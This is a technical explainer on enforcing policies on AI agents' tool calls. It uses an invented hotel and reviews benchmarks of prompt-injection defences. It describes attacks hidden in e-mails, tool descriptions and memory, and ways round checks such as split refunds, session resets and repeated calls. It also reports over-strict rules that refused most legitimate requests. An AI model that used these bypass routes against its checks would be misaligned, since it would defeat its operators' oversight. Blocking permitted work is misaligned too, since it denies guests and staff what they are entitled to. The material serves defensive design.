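Anyone who can add permit rules can also widen what agents may do. Millstone and colleagues limit this by having the data owner set the maximum permissions in one policy, which a second policy for each agent can only narrow. For example, the owner of the two hotels could set the €200 limit for both, and a manager could lower it to €100 for a new agent but not raise it to €300.

After a denial, the agent needs some explanation, but a detailed one can help an attacker. AgentCore's default refusal includes the text "No policy applies to the request". Progent gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments, which helps an agent finish legitimate work. The check built by Millstone and colleagues returns only a general failure to avoid revealing the rules to the agent. The invented hotel could reasonably tell a clerk's agent that €250 is over the limit. The model might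 then propose two refunds of €125, and both would pass unless the hotel also limits the total across calls. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, AWS now supports such limits in Dogwood, a newer language that accepts every valid Cedar rule.

### Between the decision and the change

The facts behind a decision can change before the PMS acts on it. Suppose that at 10:41 p.m. the check finds a room free on Friday and holds the guest's request for an extra night until the duty manager can review it. At 10:46 p.m. a marketplace sells the last room. The manager approves the extension at 10:50 p.m., still relying on the availability found at 10:41.

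The check should therefore fetch the facts and evaluate the policy again just before it sends the call. The call must not change after approval, or an approval for one extra night could be used for three. Millstone and colleagues specify that an approval should apply to a complete, fixed copy of the call, expire at a deadline and allow only one execution. Their published prototype stores only part of a held call and never sends it on, so their experiment did not test these requirements.

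A recheck at the gateway still leaves a gap of at least a few milliseconds when another program can change the booking. The PMS can close that gap by testing availability and changing the reservation in a single operation. Apaleo's ordinary amend operation respects availability, so a hotel should withhold the permission scope for the version that ignores it. For facts the PMS doesn't test, such as who paid, some interfaces let a program state which version of the record it read, and the PMS rejects the change if the record has been updated since.

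Retries cause a different problem. Suppose the connector sends the €120 refund, the PMS pays it, and the network loses the reply. The connector receives no reply, just as it would if the request had never reached the PMS. If it sends the request again, the guest may receive €240.

The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is a unique request key, called an idempotency key. The connector generates a key before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry. The PMS or payment provider stores the key with the result. If it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result without making another payment. If the key arrives with a different amount, it should return an error.

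Agents make duplicate refunds harder to prevent because the model can retry as well as the connector. After a timeout, the model may generate a fresh call to issue_refund, and a connector that creates a key for each tool call would treat it as a new refund. The program around the model should tie the key to the clerk's original request, or check the folio for a matching refund before allowing another. Either method could block a genuine second refund of €120, so the program should ask the clerk when it finds a match. If the PMS does not support request keys, a gateway can reduce duplicates but not rule them out, because it cannot confirm whether the request that timed out succeeded.

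### Tests of three checks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in e-mails, web pages and other material that an agent reads during office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Progent reduced the attacks' success rate against an agent running on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its tasks as it did without a defence. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

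Progent combines its rules as Cedar does, but a language model writes new ones for each task. If a clerk asked for a summary of the morning's guest e-mails, the rules might permit reading e-mail but not cancelling bookings. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules, and an injected instruction could influence what it proposes. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. If they permit no such call, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise they need approval, as only 6% of updates did.

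In the main test, Shi and colleagues approved every such update automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person instead reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The benefit also depends on the model. Attacks on an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time even without Progent, and 0.5% of the time with it.

In their test, Shi and colleagues assumed that the user is honest, which fits a clerk but not a guest who lies to the hotel's own agent. They also left out two travel attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. Rules about permitted tools would not catch these attacks, because booking a hotel is part of the agent's job.

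In Uchibeke's test, participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). At the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed, and nobody won the $5,000 prize.

In the comparison, Uchibeke describes the hardest policy as having no capabilities and a limit of $0, so the agent could not have made an honest transfer either, though elsewhere Uchibeke describes it as allowing transfers to listed recipients. The zero result is therefore good evidence that an attacker can't get past the check by persuading the model, but not that the policy could tell a proper transfer from a fraudulent one. A hotel needs a policy that can, because most of its refunds are legitimate. Uchibeke also founded APort, the company that develops the main implementation of OAP.

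AEGIS mainly checks for dangerous text. It extracts all the text in a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, such as database commands hidden in an ordinary field, and then applies the operator's rules. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques. It flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all six of which were database queries containing an "or" condition.

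These patterns would be of little use to a booking desk. A refund of €250 on the wrong reservation contains no suspicious text, so only a rule about refunds could catch it. The patterns also match e-mail addresses and card numbers, which appear in many ordinary hotel requests, so false alarms might be more common than in the test. AEGIS's log is more broadly useful. Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one, so if anyone later alters an entry, the codes no longer match.

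### How long a decision takes

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into fixed rules in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) also applies fixed rules, but uses a language model to review calls that the rules do not cover. *AGENTCAP* (2026) issues agents narrow permissions and verifies them at each call.

| System | What the measurement includes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | Evaluating the rules | 0.003 milliseconds on average |
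| *AGENTCAP* | Verifying a permission passed down through three levels | 0.15 milliseconds (median) |
| Cedar in AgentCore | Evaluating the rules | Under 1 millisecond |
| AEGIS | Intercepting the call, asking a local server and getting its decision | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |
| OAP, online service | Work on the server, without the trip over the network | 53 milliseconds (median) |
| OAP, on the user's computer | Starting a separate program and evaluating the rules | 174 milliseconds (median) |
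| *ToolFence* | A whole task, including any review by a model | 10.3 seconds, against 6.3 without a defence |

The figures measure different things, so they can't establish which system is fastest, but they show that evaluating the rules takes almost no time. Policy evaluation takes about 15 of OAP's 53 milliseconds, and most of the rest is spent looking up the agent's credential and signing the decision. OAP is slower on the user's own computer because it has to start a Python program for each decision.

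Reading the reservation from the PMS would probably be the slowest part of an automatic decision at the invented hotel, but none of these measurements includes it. Even a few hundred milliseconds would hardly matter to a clerk, who already waits several seconds for the model. Calling a second model adds a more noticeable delay. *NOMOS* compares its fixed rules with a check that used a language model to judge each change. That check made 347 extra model calls in 250 simulated conversations, while the fixed rules made none.

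## How are written house rules turned into rules that software can enforce?

The refund rules in the last section were easy to write in Cedar because they began as amounts and labels. Most house rules sit in documents for staff, who fill the gaps with common sense. Suppose the owner of the two invented hotels wants the front desk's agent to cancel reservations too. The staff handbook has a cancellation policy of four sentences:

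> Guests may cancel free of charge until 6 p.m. on the day before arrival. After that, we charge the first night, unless the guest sends a doctor's note. For non-refundable bookings we keep the full price, except in exceptional circumstances. Always tell the guest the fee and get a clear yes before cancelling.

### Which clauses can software test?

| Clause | What a check needs | Who or what can decide |
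|---|---|---|
| Free until 6 p.m. the day before arrival | The arrival date and the hotel's local time | Software, from the PMS |
| First night charged after that | The price of the first night | Software, from the PMS |
| Unless the guest sends a doctor's note | Whether a note has arrived | Software, once someone has recorded the note |
| Full price kept for non-refundable bookings | The rate plan and the total price | Software, from the PMS |
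| Except in exceptional circumstances | A judgement about the guest's situation | A person |
| Tell the guest the fee and get a clear yes | What the guest saw and answered | Software, if the guest answers through a form; otherwise someone has to read the conversation |

The PMS has no field for a doctor's note. The hotel could add a tick box that only a duty manager can set, and a rule could then check whether it is ticked. The owner could also replace "exceptional circumstances" with a list, such as a death in the family or a cancelled flight. That would make the clause easier to test but change the policy, because a guest with an equally good reason that isn't on the list would pay the full price.

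Real policies have a similar mixture. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the airline policy from the second version of τ-bench into 43 requirements. A check can test 14 of them from the tool call's arguments. Another 27 depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup, and two require steps in a particular order. None of the online shop's 28 requirements can be tested from the arguments alone, because the shop's tools mostly take identification numbers. The hotel's cancel_reservation tool has the same drawback.

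### From plain English to Cedar

The house rules in the handbook are worded too loosely for the AWS service that drafts rules in Cedar, a policy language. According to AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a rule should state who may act, which tool they may use and under what conditions. A condition needs a specific limit such as "less than $10,000" instead of "when the amount is reasonable". A condition of the form "A or B and C" can be read two ways, so it must be rewritten to show which terms belong together.

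The owner might therefore submit this: "Allow users with role front-desk to cancel reservations when the rate is refundable and one of two things is true: it is not yet past the free-cancellation deadline and the fee is 0, or it is past the deadline and the fee is the price of the first night." By this point, the owner has done most of the translation. A suitable Cedar rule would be:

```
permit(
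  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"HotelPMS___cancel_reservation",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<hotel gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "front-desk" &&
  context.input.rate_type == "refundable" &&
  (
    (context.system.now <= context.input.free_until &&
     context.input.fee == 0) ||
    (context.system.now > context.input.free_until &&
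     context.input.fee == context.input.first_night)
  )
};
```

The symbol || means "or". For the rule to work, the cancel tool must take a fee as well as a reservation number, and the interceptor must add the rate type, the deadline and the price of the first night from the PMS. The rule leaves out the check on the clerk's hotel, which would be the same as in the refund rule. It also deliberately omits non-refundable bookings and doctor's notes, so default deny blocks the agent from handling them and a clerk has to.

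AWS describes two automatic checks on such a draft. The first compares it with a schema, a list of the available tools and their fields that AWS generates from the tool descriptions, and rejects a draft that mentions a field the tool doesn't have. The second, Cedar Analysis, turns the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. The errors go back to the model, which corrects the draft. In the last step of AWS's guide, the customer checks that the result matches the requirements.

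### What Cedar Analysis proves

If the model had written && instead of || between the two halves of the cancellation rule, the time would have to be both before and after the deadline, so the rule could never permit anything. Cedar Analysis detects this mistake and the opposite one, a rule whose conditions are always true. It covers every call that the schema allows, while ordinary testing tries only a sample.

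When someone attaches rules to a gateway, Cedar Analysis checks them together. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Together they block every gold refund, though each looks sensible alone. If the analysis finds a conflict like this, AWS refuses to attach the rules and returns a description of the problem.

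The most useful function of Cedar Analysis for a hotel may be comparing two versions of a rule. In an AWS example, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and an editor then limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but it permits more, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar Analysis reports the new version as "more permissive", so an owner who meant to tighten the rule would see the mistake immediately.

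These checks do not show that the rule is the one the owner wanted. If the model had translated the handbook's first sentence without the third, its rule would lack the line about the rate type, and the agent could cancel a non-refundable booking two days before arrival at no charge. That rule would still pass every check above, because it permits some calls, refuses others and conflicts with no other rule. The checks also do not cover the interceptor, so the Cedar rule would still pass if the interceptor set the deadline to 6 p.m. on the day of arrival instead of the day before.

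### Checking a rule against what the owner meant

Software can compare a rule with the owner's intentions only if someone has stated those intentions precisely. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer first approves small statements, each shown next to the sentence it came from. The program combines these statements into floors, which are calls the finished policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's analyser checks it against the floors and ceilings.

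For the invented hotels, one floor might be that a clerk's agent can cancel a refundable booking before the deadline at no charge, and a ceiling might be that it can never cancel a non-refundable one. The faulty rule above would break the ceiling, and the analyser would return an example of a call that should have failed. The model could then use that example to tighten the rule.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements that already had a correct Cedar policy. AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. It finished 197 cases, and all 197 policies passed their proofs, but 19 of them, about one in ten, were still wrong. All 19 had incorrect floors or ceilings, and in 17 these required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denied.

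The share could well be higher for a hotel's handbook, because a model wrote the study's test requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most real documents. The study also doesn't evaluate how well people review.

A reviewer has to check the schema's vocabulary as well as the rules. In the paper's example, band members may download their band's album. If the schema records only that someone has the role "band member", a member of any band can download it, and no later check can detect the error. The invented hotels would have the same problem if their schema recorded that a clerk works at a front desk but not which hotel's.

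### Rules that refuse too much

A rule can also be so strict that the agent can't do its job. *NOMOS* reports that when a small open model drafted the rules, 37% of those for the airline and 13% of those for the shop had structural defects. One rule required the customer to be authenticated before any tool could run, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the start. Another required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. A leading model made fewer such mistakes, but one of its rules would have blocked all 14 airline tools.

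*NOMOS* finds these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. This comparison cannot find a rule that works but has the wrong meaning, so *NOMOS* also replays recorded conversations and counts how many calls the rule would have refused in runs that ended well. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. In the replay, it refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

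The invented hotels could replay last month's cancellations against the new rule in the same way. If the rule refuses many that clerks handled properly, it is probably wrong. A replay is much less likely to reveal a rule that allows too much, because clerks rarely refund non-refundable bookings and the records therefore contain few calls that the rule should refuse.

Translated rules can block much of what an agent tries to do. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had one model translate an 88-rule policy for agents that use medical records into Cedar, and a second model compare the drafts with the original text. Earlier researchers had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed ordinary tasks, the new rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Many of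 those runs did break the policy, most often because the agent hadn't restated the patient's identity or obtained confirmation. The study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, but a hospital would also want to know whether the agent could still do its work. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off rules that are too restrictive.

### Dogwood and the guest's yes

The handbook's last sentence requires the guest's agreement before the cancellation. Cedar can restrict a single action but cannot describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). AWS's newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on what happened earlier in the same session.

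AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that the gateway permits only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. The hotel could adapt it by adding a tool called confirm_fee, which texts the guest the fee with a yes button and returns the answer. The permit rule for cancellations would then get a second condition:

```
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"HotelPMS___confirm_fee"::response{
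      eventResource: resource,
      input.reservation: context.input.reservation,
      input.fee: context.input.fee,
      output.agreed: true
    }
}
```

The reservation and the fee must both match what the guest agreed to, so agreement to a fee of €0 does not cover a fee of €140. The owner has to add this condition to the existing rule. If the owner wrote it as a separate permit rule, either rule alone would be enough to allow a cancellation, and a guest who had agreed to pay nothing could cancel free of charge at any time.

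Dogwood can also count earlier calls or add up their amounts, which would catch a refund split in two to stay under the limit. But the history covers only one session, and the program that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, so an agent's software can reset the total by starting a new session. Conditions also can't use calls more than 24 hours old, so a guest who agrees on Monday and hears nothing until Wednesday has to agree again.

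### The airline policy as code

The airline policy in τ²-bench is a good test for compiled rules. The policy warns twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026).

An IBM team was among the first to turn the policy into code automatically. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, which writes a small checking program for each tool. A model first matches passages of the policy to tools. For example, it should split the cancellation passage into three parts: the 24-hour window and flights the airline cancelled, the insurance requirement for cheaper tickets, and the customer's confirmation. The model then writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests, turns them into tests, and rewrites the checking program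 until the program passes or the attempts run out.

Errors occur both when passages are matched to tools and when they are turned into programs. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that people had linked to the tools. The resulting programs passed an average of 75% of 61 handwritten tests, or 82% when people supplied the matching. Irrelevant passages also made the matching worse, so a hotel should probably give the model its cancellation rules rather than the whole handbook.

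Even so, the programs helped when Zwerdling and colleagues tested them on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With ToolGuard, the agent's success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* now offers ToolGuard to developers who build agents with Langflow.

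Those 22 tasks can't show whether the programs also block permitted changes. Kang and colleagues later ran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks with a newer agent. In the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse, its success rate rose from 87% to 97%. In the 26 tasks where it should make a permitted change, its success rate fell from 43% to 21%. With similar results, a hotel would have fewer wrongful cancellations, but many more guests would wait for a clerk to make changes they were entitled to.

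Rules that have passed more checks work better. With the rules from *NOMOS*, the share of the airline agent's changes that broke a policy clause fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent completed more tasks consistently. It also attempted fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted 45 rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and people corrected them. The rules are for the airline, the shop and a telephone company, and they cover only the policy clauses that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two of the final rules are still stricter than the policies.

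### A model that reads the policy instead

The alternative is to have a second model read the policy and the conversation while the agent works. This model can judge whether "fine, go ahead" counts as a clear yes, whereas a compiled rule would need the user to press a button. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a model go through a checklist before each call that would change a record.

PolicyGuide, a system built by Kang and colleagues, first uses a model to turn the policy into a flow chart, with steps such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and obtaining consent. Each time the customer writes, a judging model determines which steps are complete and gives the agent its next instruction. Tools that change records stay locked until the judging model finds that their prerequisites are met.

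PolicyGuide's lock removes only the first unauthorised call after each customer message. It then stays open until the customer writes again, so an agent that repeats the call straight away gets through. If the judging model fails to respond properly, the conversation continues without its judgement.

Kang and colleagues tested the systems on 278 tasks in three invented businesses, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

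| Tasks | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, all 50 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Airline, 24 that call for a refusal | 75% | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| Airline, 26 that call for a permitted change | 19% | 19% | 19% | 35% |
| Online shop, 114 | 60% | not tested | 61% | 61% |
| Telephone company, 114 | 19% | not tested | 20% | 61% |

Most of PolicyGuide's advantage comes from the telephone company tasks, where more than half of the policy's requirements depend on the order of steps. Its lead over ToolGuard and PolicyGuard on the airline tasks and its gain in the shop are both small enough to be due to chance. The invented hotels' cancellation policy has one requirement about order, so it looks more like the airline's policy. A stronger agent also gains less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's airline result rose from 72% to 78% with either PolicyGuard or PolicyGuide.

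The flow chart is fixed, but the judging model decides whether each step is complete, and it can be wrong. In tests by Kang and colleagues, simulated customers made false claims to obtain forbidden changes. The customers succeeded in 20% of attempts against the unguarded agent, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 8.7% against PolicyGuide. A correct compiled rule that takes the deadline from the PMS would return the same result however hard the customer pressed. PolicyGuide also costs about $0.40 per airline conversation and makes conversations take more than five times as long.

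Kang and colleagues advise against using PolicyGuide as the only control on high-stakes actions. The invented hotels could leave the deadline and the fee to the Cedar rule, and use a judging model only for guests who answer in their own words instead of pressing the button. If the model mistook "let me think about it" for a yes, the hotel would cancel a booking the guest still wanted, but it would charge the right fee.

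## How can a check take account of earlier steps and of where data came from?

The refund rule at the invented hotels lets front desk staff refund less than €200 at a time. Suppose the guest in room 212 complains about the air conditioning on Monday, the noise on Tuesday and the shower on Wednesday, and a different clerk asks the agent for a €180 refund each day. All three calls pass because each comes from the right role at the right property and is below the limit. The hotel has refunded €540 in total, although nobody lied and each refund looked reasonable to the clerk who asked for it.

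The owner could add a limit of €300 per stay, so that the first refund passes and the check refuses the second, which would bring the total to €360. A rule that tests only the current call cannot apply this limit, because Tuesday's call contains nothing about Monday's refund.

A check on price changes has to store the price at the start of the day and measure every cut against it. Otherwise, if a rule lets an agent lower a price by at most 10% per call, seven permitted calls can take a €180 room down to about €86.

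### Keeping a running total

For each stay, the check needs the limit, the total already paid, and the total held for refunds that it has sent but the PMS has not confirmed. It allows a new refund only if

paid + held + new refund ≤ limit.

The check adds the refund amount to the held total before it sends the call. When the PMS confirms the refund, the amount moves from held to paid. If the PMS rejects the refund, the check releases the amount. If no reply arrives, the amount stays held, because the guest may already have the money.

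| Event, with a €300 limit | Paid | Held |
|---|---|---|
| The check allows a €180 refund and sends it | €0 | €180 |
| The network loses the reply | €0 | €180 |
| A clerk asks for another €180; the check refuses, because the total could reach €360 | €0 | €180 |
| A clerk asks for €100; the check allows it and the PMS confirms it | €100 | €180 |
| An accountant finds that the first refund never reached the PMS | €100 | €0 |

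*ToolFence* reserves one use of a permission before a call and returns it if the action definitely did not happen. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the use reserved until someone finds out what happened. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a stricter system, in which every attempt counts permanently, even if the tool then fails. *Agent libOS* (2026), which budgets agents' use of tools and computing resources, releases a reservation if the operation certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the maximum as used.

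Returning the amount after every failure would be risky. Dyad, an AI app builder that Shivakumar and colleagues examined, does this with its users' free messages, where a mistake gives a user one extra message. With refunds, a lost reply could lead the hotel to pay the same €180 twice. Counting every attempt permanently avoids that, but after a network fault the guest gets nothing until a clerk issues the refund in the PMS. A held total suits a hotel better, as long as somebody looks into the held amounts.

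Two clerks may also ask for refunds at the same moment. If the check reads the total for both requests before it records either, it finds €0 both times and allows both refunds. To prevent this, *ToolFence* tests the limit and reserves the use in one indivisible step, and Agenra handles one call at a time.

The total also has to cover the whole stay. Dogwood's totals cover only one session, so the total would probably restart from zero for Tuesday's clerk. Refunds that clerks issue directly in the PMS should count too. It is probably simplest for the check to read past refunds from the folio and store only the held amounts itself.

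Agenra and ToolFence would both need an extension to apply the €300 limit, because their quotas count uses, not euros. A quota of one refund per stay would stop the second €180 refund, but it would also stop a €20 refund for a missing breakfast.

### One account number, two sources

A payment can be for the right amount and still go to the wrong person. Suppose the owner of the invented hotels also manages holiday flats for other people and pays them their share of the rent each month. An agent proposes to pay €2,400 to the owner of flat 17, into an account ending in 0932. If the agent took the account number from the owner's record in the PMS, the payment is probably fine. If it took the number from an e-mail that arrived this morning, the sender may be a thief. The tool call is the same in both cases.

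When the PMS already has an account number on file, the check can compare it with the number in the request, or the connector can fill in the number from the record. An e-mailed number that matches the record does no harm. The source matters more when there is no record to compare with, for example when a new plumber sends an invoice or the agent has calculated the amount itself.

Comparing a payment with the record can also fail. An agent that acts on the e-mail could first copy the new account number into the owner's record and then pay the account on file. The payment would match the PMS only because the agent had just changed it. Unless the system stores where the number came from, the check has to stop the change to the record. Such a change is a good candidate for a person's approval.

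### How labels follow a value

The general remedy is to record each value's provenance (where it came from) and keep that record attached when the agent reuses the value. In Agenra, an agent refers to earlier results by handles, which are names for stored values. To use an account number, the agent puts the number's handle in the call, and the monitor retrieves the stored number and its provenance label. The model therefore cannot present a number from an e-mail as one from the PMS.

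An Agenra label has three parts: how sensitive the value is (s), a set of categories such as bank details (C), and whether somebody has declared its source trusted (t). When an operation uses two values, the monitor combines their labels:

(s₁, C₁, t₁) ⊔ (s₂, C₂, t₂) = (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the higher sensitivity and all the categories, and it counts as trusted only if both inputs were trusted. Suppose the agent takes €2,700 of rent from the PMS and subtracts a €300 repair bill it found in an e-mail. The €2,400 payout is untrusted, even though most of it comes from the hotel's own records.

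Labels are harder to track once a model has rewritten the data. After a model reads 20 e-mails, a number in its next message could have come from any of them. The cautious choice is to label everything it writes from then on as untrusted, but then the agent could make almost no payments.

One influential answer is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It combines labels on data, which security researchers have used since the 1970s, with a split between two models that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads e-mails and other outside text and extracts values from them. An ordinary program called an interpreter then runs the steps, attaches labels to the values and checks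 each tool call against policy.

If the manager of the holiday flats asks such an agent to pay October's rent to the owners, the planner might write a loop that reads each owner's record and pays the account in it. An e-mail cannot add a step, because the planner never reads it. If the plan does take an account number from an e-mail, the label lets a policy refuse the payment. But CaMeL is slow. *ToolFence* tested it and found that it took 81.7 seconds per task, about 13 times as long as an agent without a defence.

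Later designs extend CaMeL or use similar labels. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines systems with several agents, where an instruction hidden in a database can reach the planning model of a second agent, such as one that sends e-mail. *Trident* (2026) checks the label of every argument. If a call satisfies the general policy but fails a rule written for the current task, Trident refers the call to the user instead of refusing it.

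### Agenra's contracts

Agenra is designed to defend against an attacker who can place instructions in documents, messages or tool results. Its monitor should block a forbidden call even if the agent proposes it deliberately. The design assumes that developers correctly declare what each tool does and which sources are reliable, and that the agent cannot bypass the monitor.

Before the agent starts, the developer's software installs a contract for the task. For the October payout, it could look roughly like this:

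```
contract october_payout {
  resolve account: OwnerRecord(owner: "flat-17") -> iban
  user: [
    owner.read("flat-17") { args: [owner] },
    payout.send(@account) {
      args: [recipient, amount],
      quota: 1,
      where: { amount: range(1, 2400) }
    }
  ]
  application: same
}
```

The second line creates an empty slot called "account", which only the bank account field (iban) of that owner's record can fill. Until the lookup succeeds, the agent cannot pay anyone. The next lines permit one payout of at most €2,400 to the account in the slot. The user's permissions and the application's separate limit must both allow the call, and in this example the two are identical. If a second lookup returns a different account number, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task, so someone who changes the record halfway through gets no payment.

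An origin rule can also require that an argument come from a particular tool. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to a colleague, Alice, once. The message must come from the tool that removes the private fields, so identical text from any other source doesn't qualify.

A small core written in Lean makes these decisions. Its proofs show that it applies the rules as defined, but they do not cover the Python code that translates the policy and calls the tools.

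When permissions run out after use, widening one can have unexpected effects. Suppose a clerk's agent has a list of two permissions, the first to refund reservation 4418 once and the second to refund reservation 4417 once. The owner then widens the first to cover either reservation. When the agent refunds 4417, Agenra uses the first permission that fits, which is now the widened one. Only the permission for 4417 remains, so the agent can refund 4417 a second time but can no longer refund 4418.

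Agenra can check a change like this in advance. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to permission lists, of which 21 kept every existing workflow running. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the other 30. But a certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota from one message to two keeps every existing workflow running but also permits a second message.

The trials with real agents were small. Each compared an agent with no guard, one with a simple guard written by hand, and one with Agenra. Without an attack, two models, Qwen and Hermes, delivered the report in all five runs in each setup. Under fixed attacks, unguarded Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs and unguarded Hermes in 1 of 20. Both guards prevented this in every run. However, under attack Qwen completed only 5 of 20 deliveries and Hermes 10 of 20, with or without a guard.

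These results support having a check outside the model, but they give little reason to prefer Agenra to the handwritten guard, which blocked the same attacks. In tests on GitHub tasks with the newer models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, no attack succeeded even without a guard.

The researchers have not studied how easily developers can write these contracts. Agenra's search for forbidden sequences of calls also slows down as tasks get longer. For the report task, it took 0.8 seconds to explore every sequence of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight.

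### Permissions from the user's request

Someone has to write an Agenra contract before the agent starts. *ToolFence* has a language model write the permissions for each task. The model receives the user's request, the hotel's rules and a reviewed list of tools, but no e-mails, web pages or tool results. An attacker who controls that outside text therefore cannot influence the initial permissions.

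ToolFence assumes that the attacker can change outside text, including the tool descriptions the agent reads, but not the user's request. This assumption fits better when the user is an employee than when the user is a guest. If a guest asks the invented hotel's agent for a €180 refund, the permissions are based on that request, and only the hotel's own rules can block the refund.

Each permission specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where each argument may come from. For example, the manager of the holiday flats might type "Pay October's rent to the owner of flat 17".

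| Type of argument | Requirement | In the payout |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The exact value appears in the request or a trusted record fixed in advance | The flat number |
| Derived | The value appears in a named field returned by a named tool | The account number, from the owner's record |
| Free | None | The reference text |

When the agent proposes the payment, a fixed program compares each value with its requirement. An account number from an e-mail fails, even if the tool and the amount are right. If the agent needs a tool that the permissions don't include, a second model, isolated from the agent, reviews whether to allow it. This model receives the request and the kind of source each argument would have, but not the values. Even if it approves, the fixed program still checks the call.

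The researchers tested ToolFence on four benchmarks that hide instructions in different places. The table gives their results for an agent running on Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Successful attacks, without and with ToolFence | Tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | E-mails, web pages and other data | 21.2%, 0% | 55.2%, 62.1% |
| ASB | Tool results and the agent's stored memory | 40.2%, 4.2% | 46.3%, 48.4% |
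| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 38.1%, 6.1% | 43.4%, 56.2% |
| AgentLAB | Spread over many records | 76.3%, 29.4% | 35.1%, 50.3% |

Without attacks, ToolFence lowered the task completion rate by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Checking where arguments came from provided most of its protection. On ASB with another model, Llama 3.3, removing those checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model hardly changed the attack success rate but lowered the task completion rate from 44.3% to 35.8%, because the first set of permissions often left out a step the task needed.

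In a further test, the researchers applied the limits one after another to 285 unauthorised proposals to measure how much each limit adds. Restricting the tool stopped 31 proposals, and restricting the source of the arguments stopped 23 more. Requiring the right stage of the task stopped 113, and limiting the number of uses stopped another 113. These proportions reflect the test's design, because the researchers deliberately added calls at the wrong stage and repeated calls. Still, the rules about the tool and the source let through all 226 proposals that the last two limits stopped, just as the €200 rule lets through the second and third refund.

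Five proposals got past every limit, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". ToolFence treats the request as authoritative, so it cannot detect that somebody deceived the user before the task began. The researchers describe the attacks spread over many records as the largest remaining weakness. By the time the harmful step appears, it can look like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may grant overly broad permission.

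### When a model supplies the facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help establish the facts and fixed rules to make the decision. For each proposed call, the model answers narrow questions with a limited set of answers, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. For the payout, it might classify the account number as coming from an e-mail, and a rule would block the payment.

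This makes ActGov easier to add to an existing agent than Agenra, because nobody has to track every value through the program. But ActGov's model has to infer where a value came from, whereas Agenra records it. If the model wrongly infers that the account number came from the owner's record, the check will approve a payment it should have blocked, even if the rule is correct.

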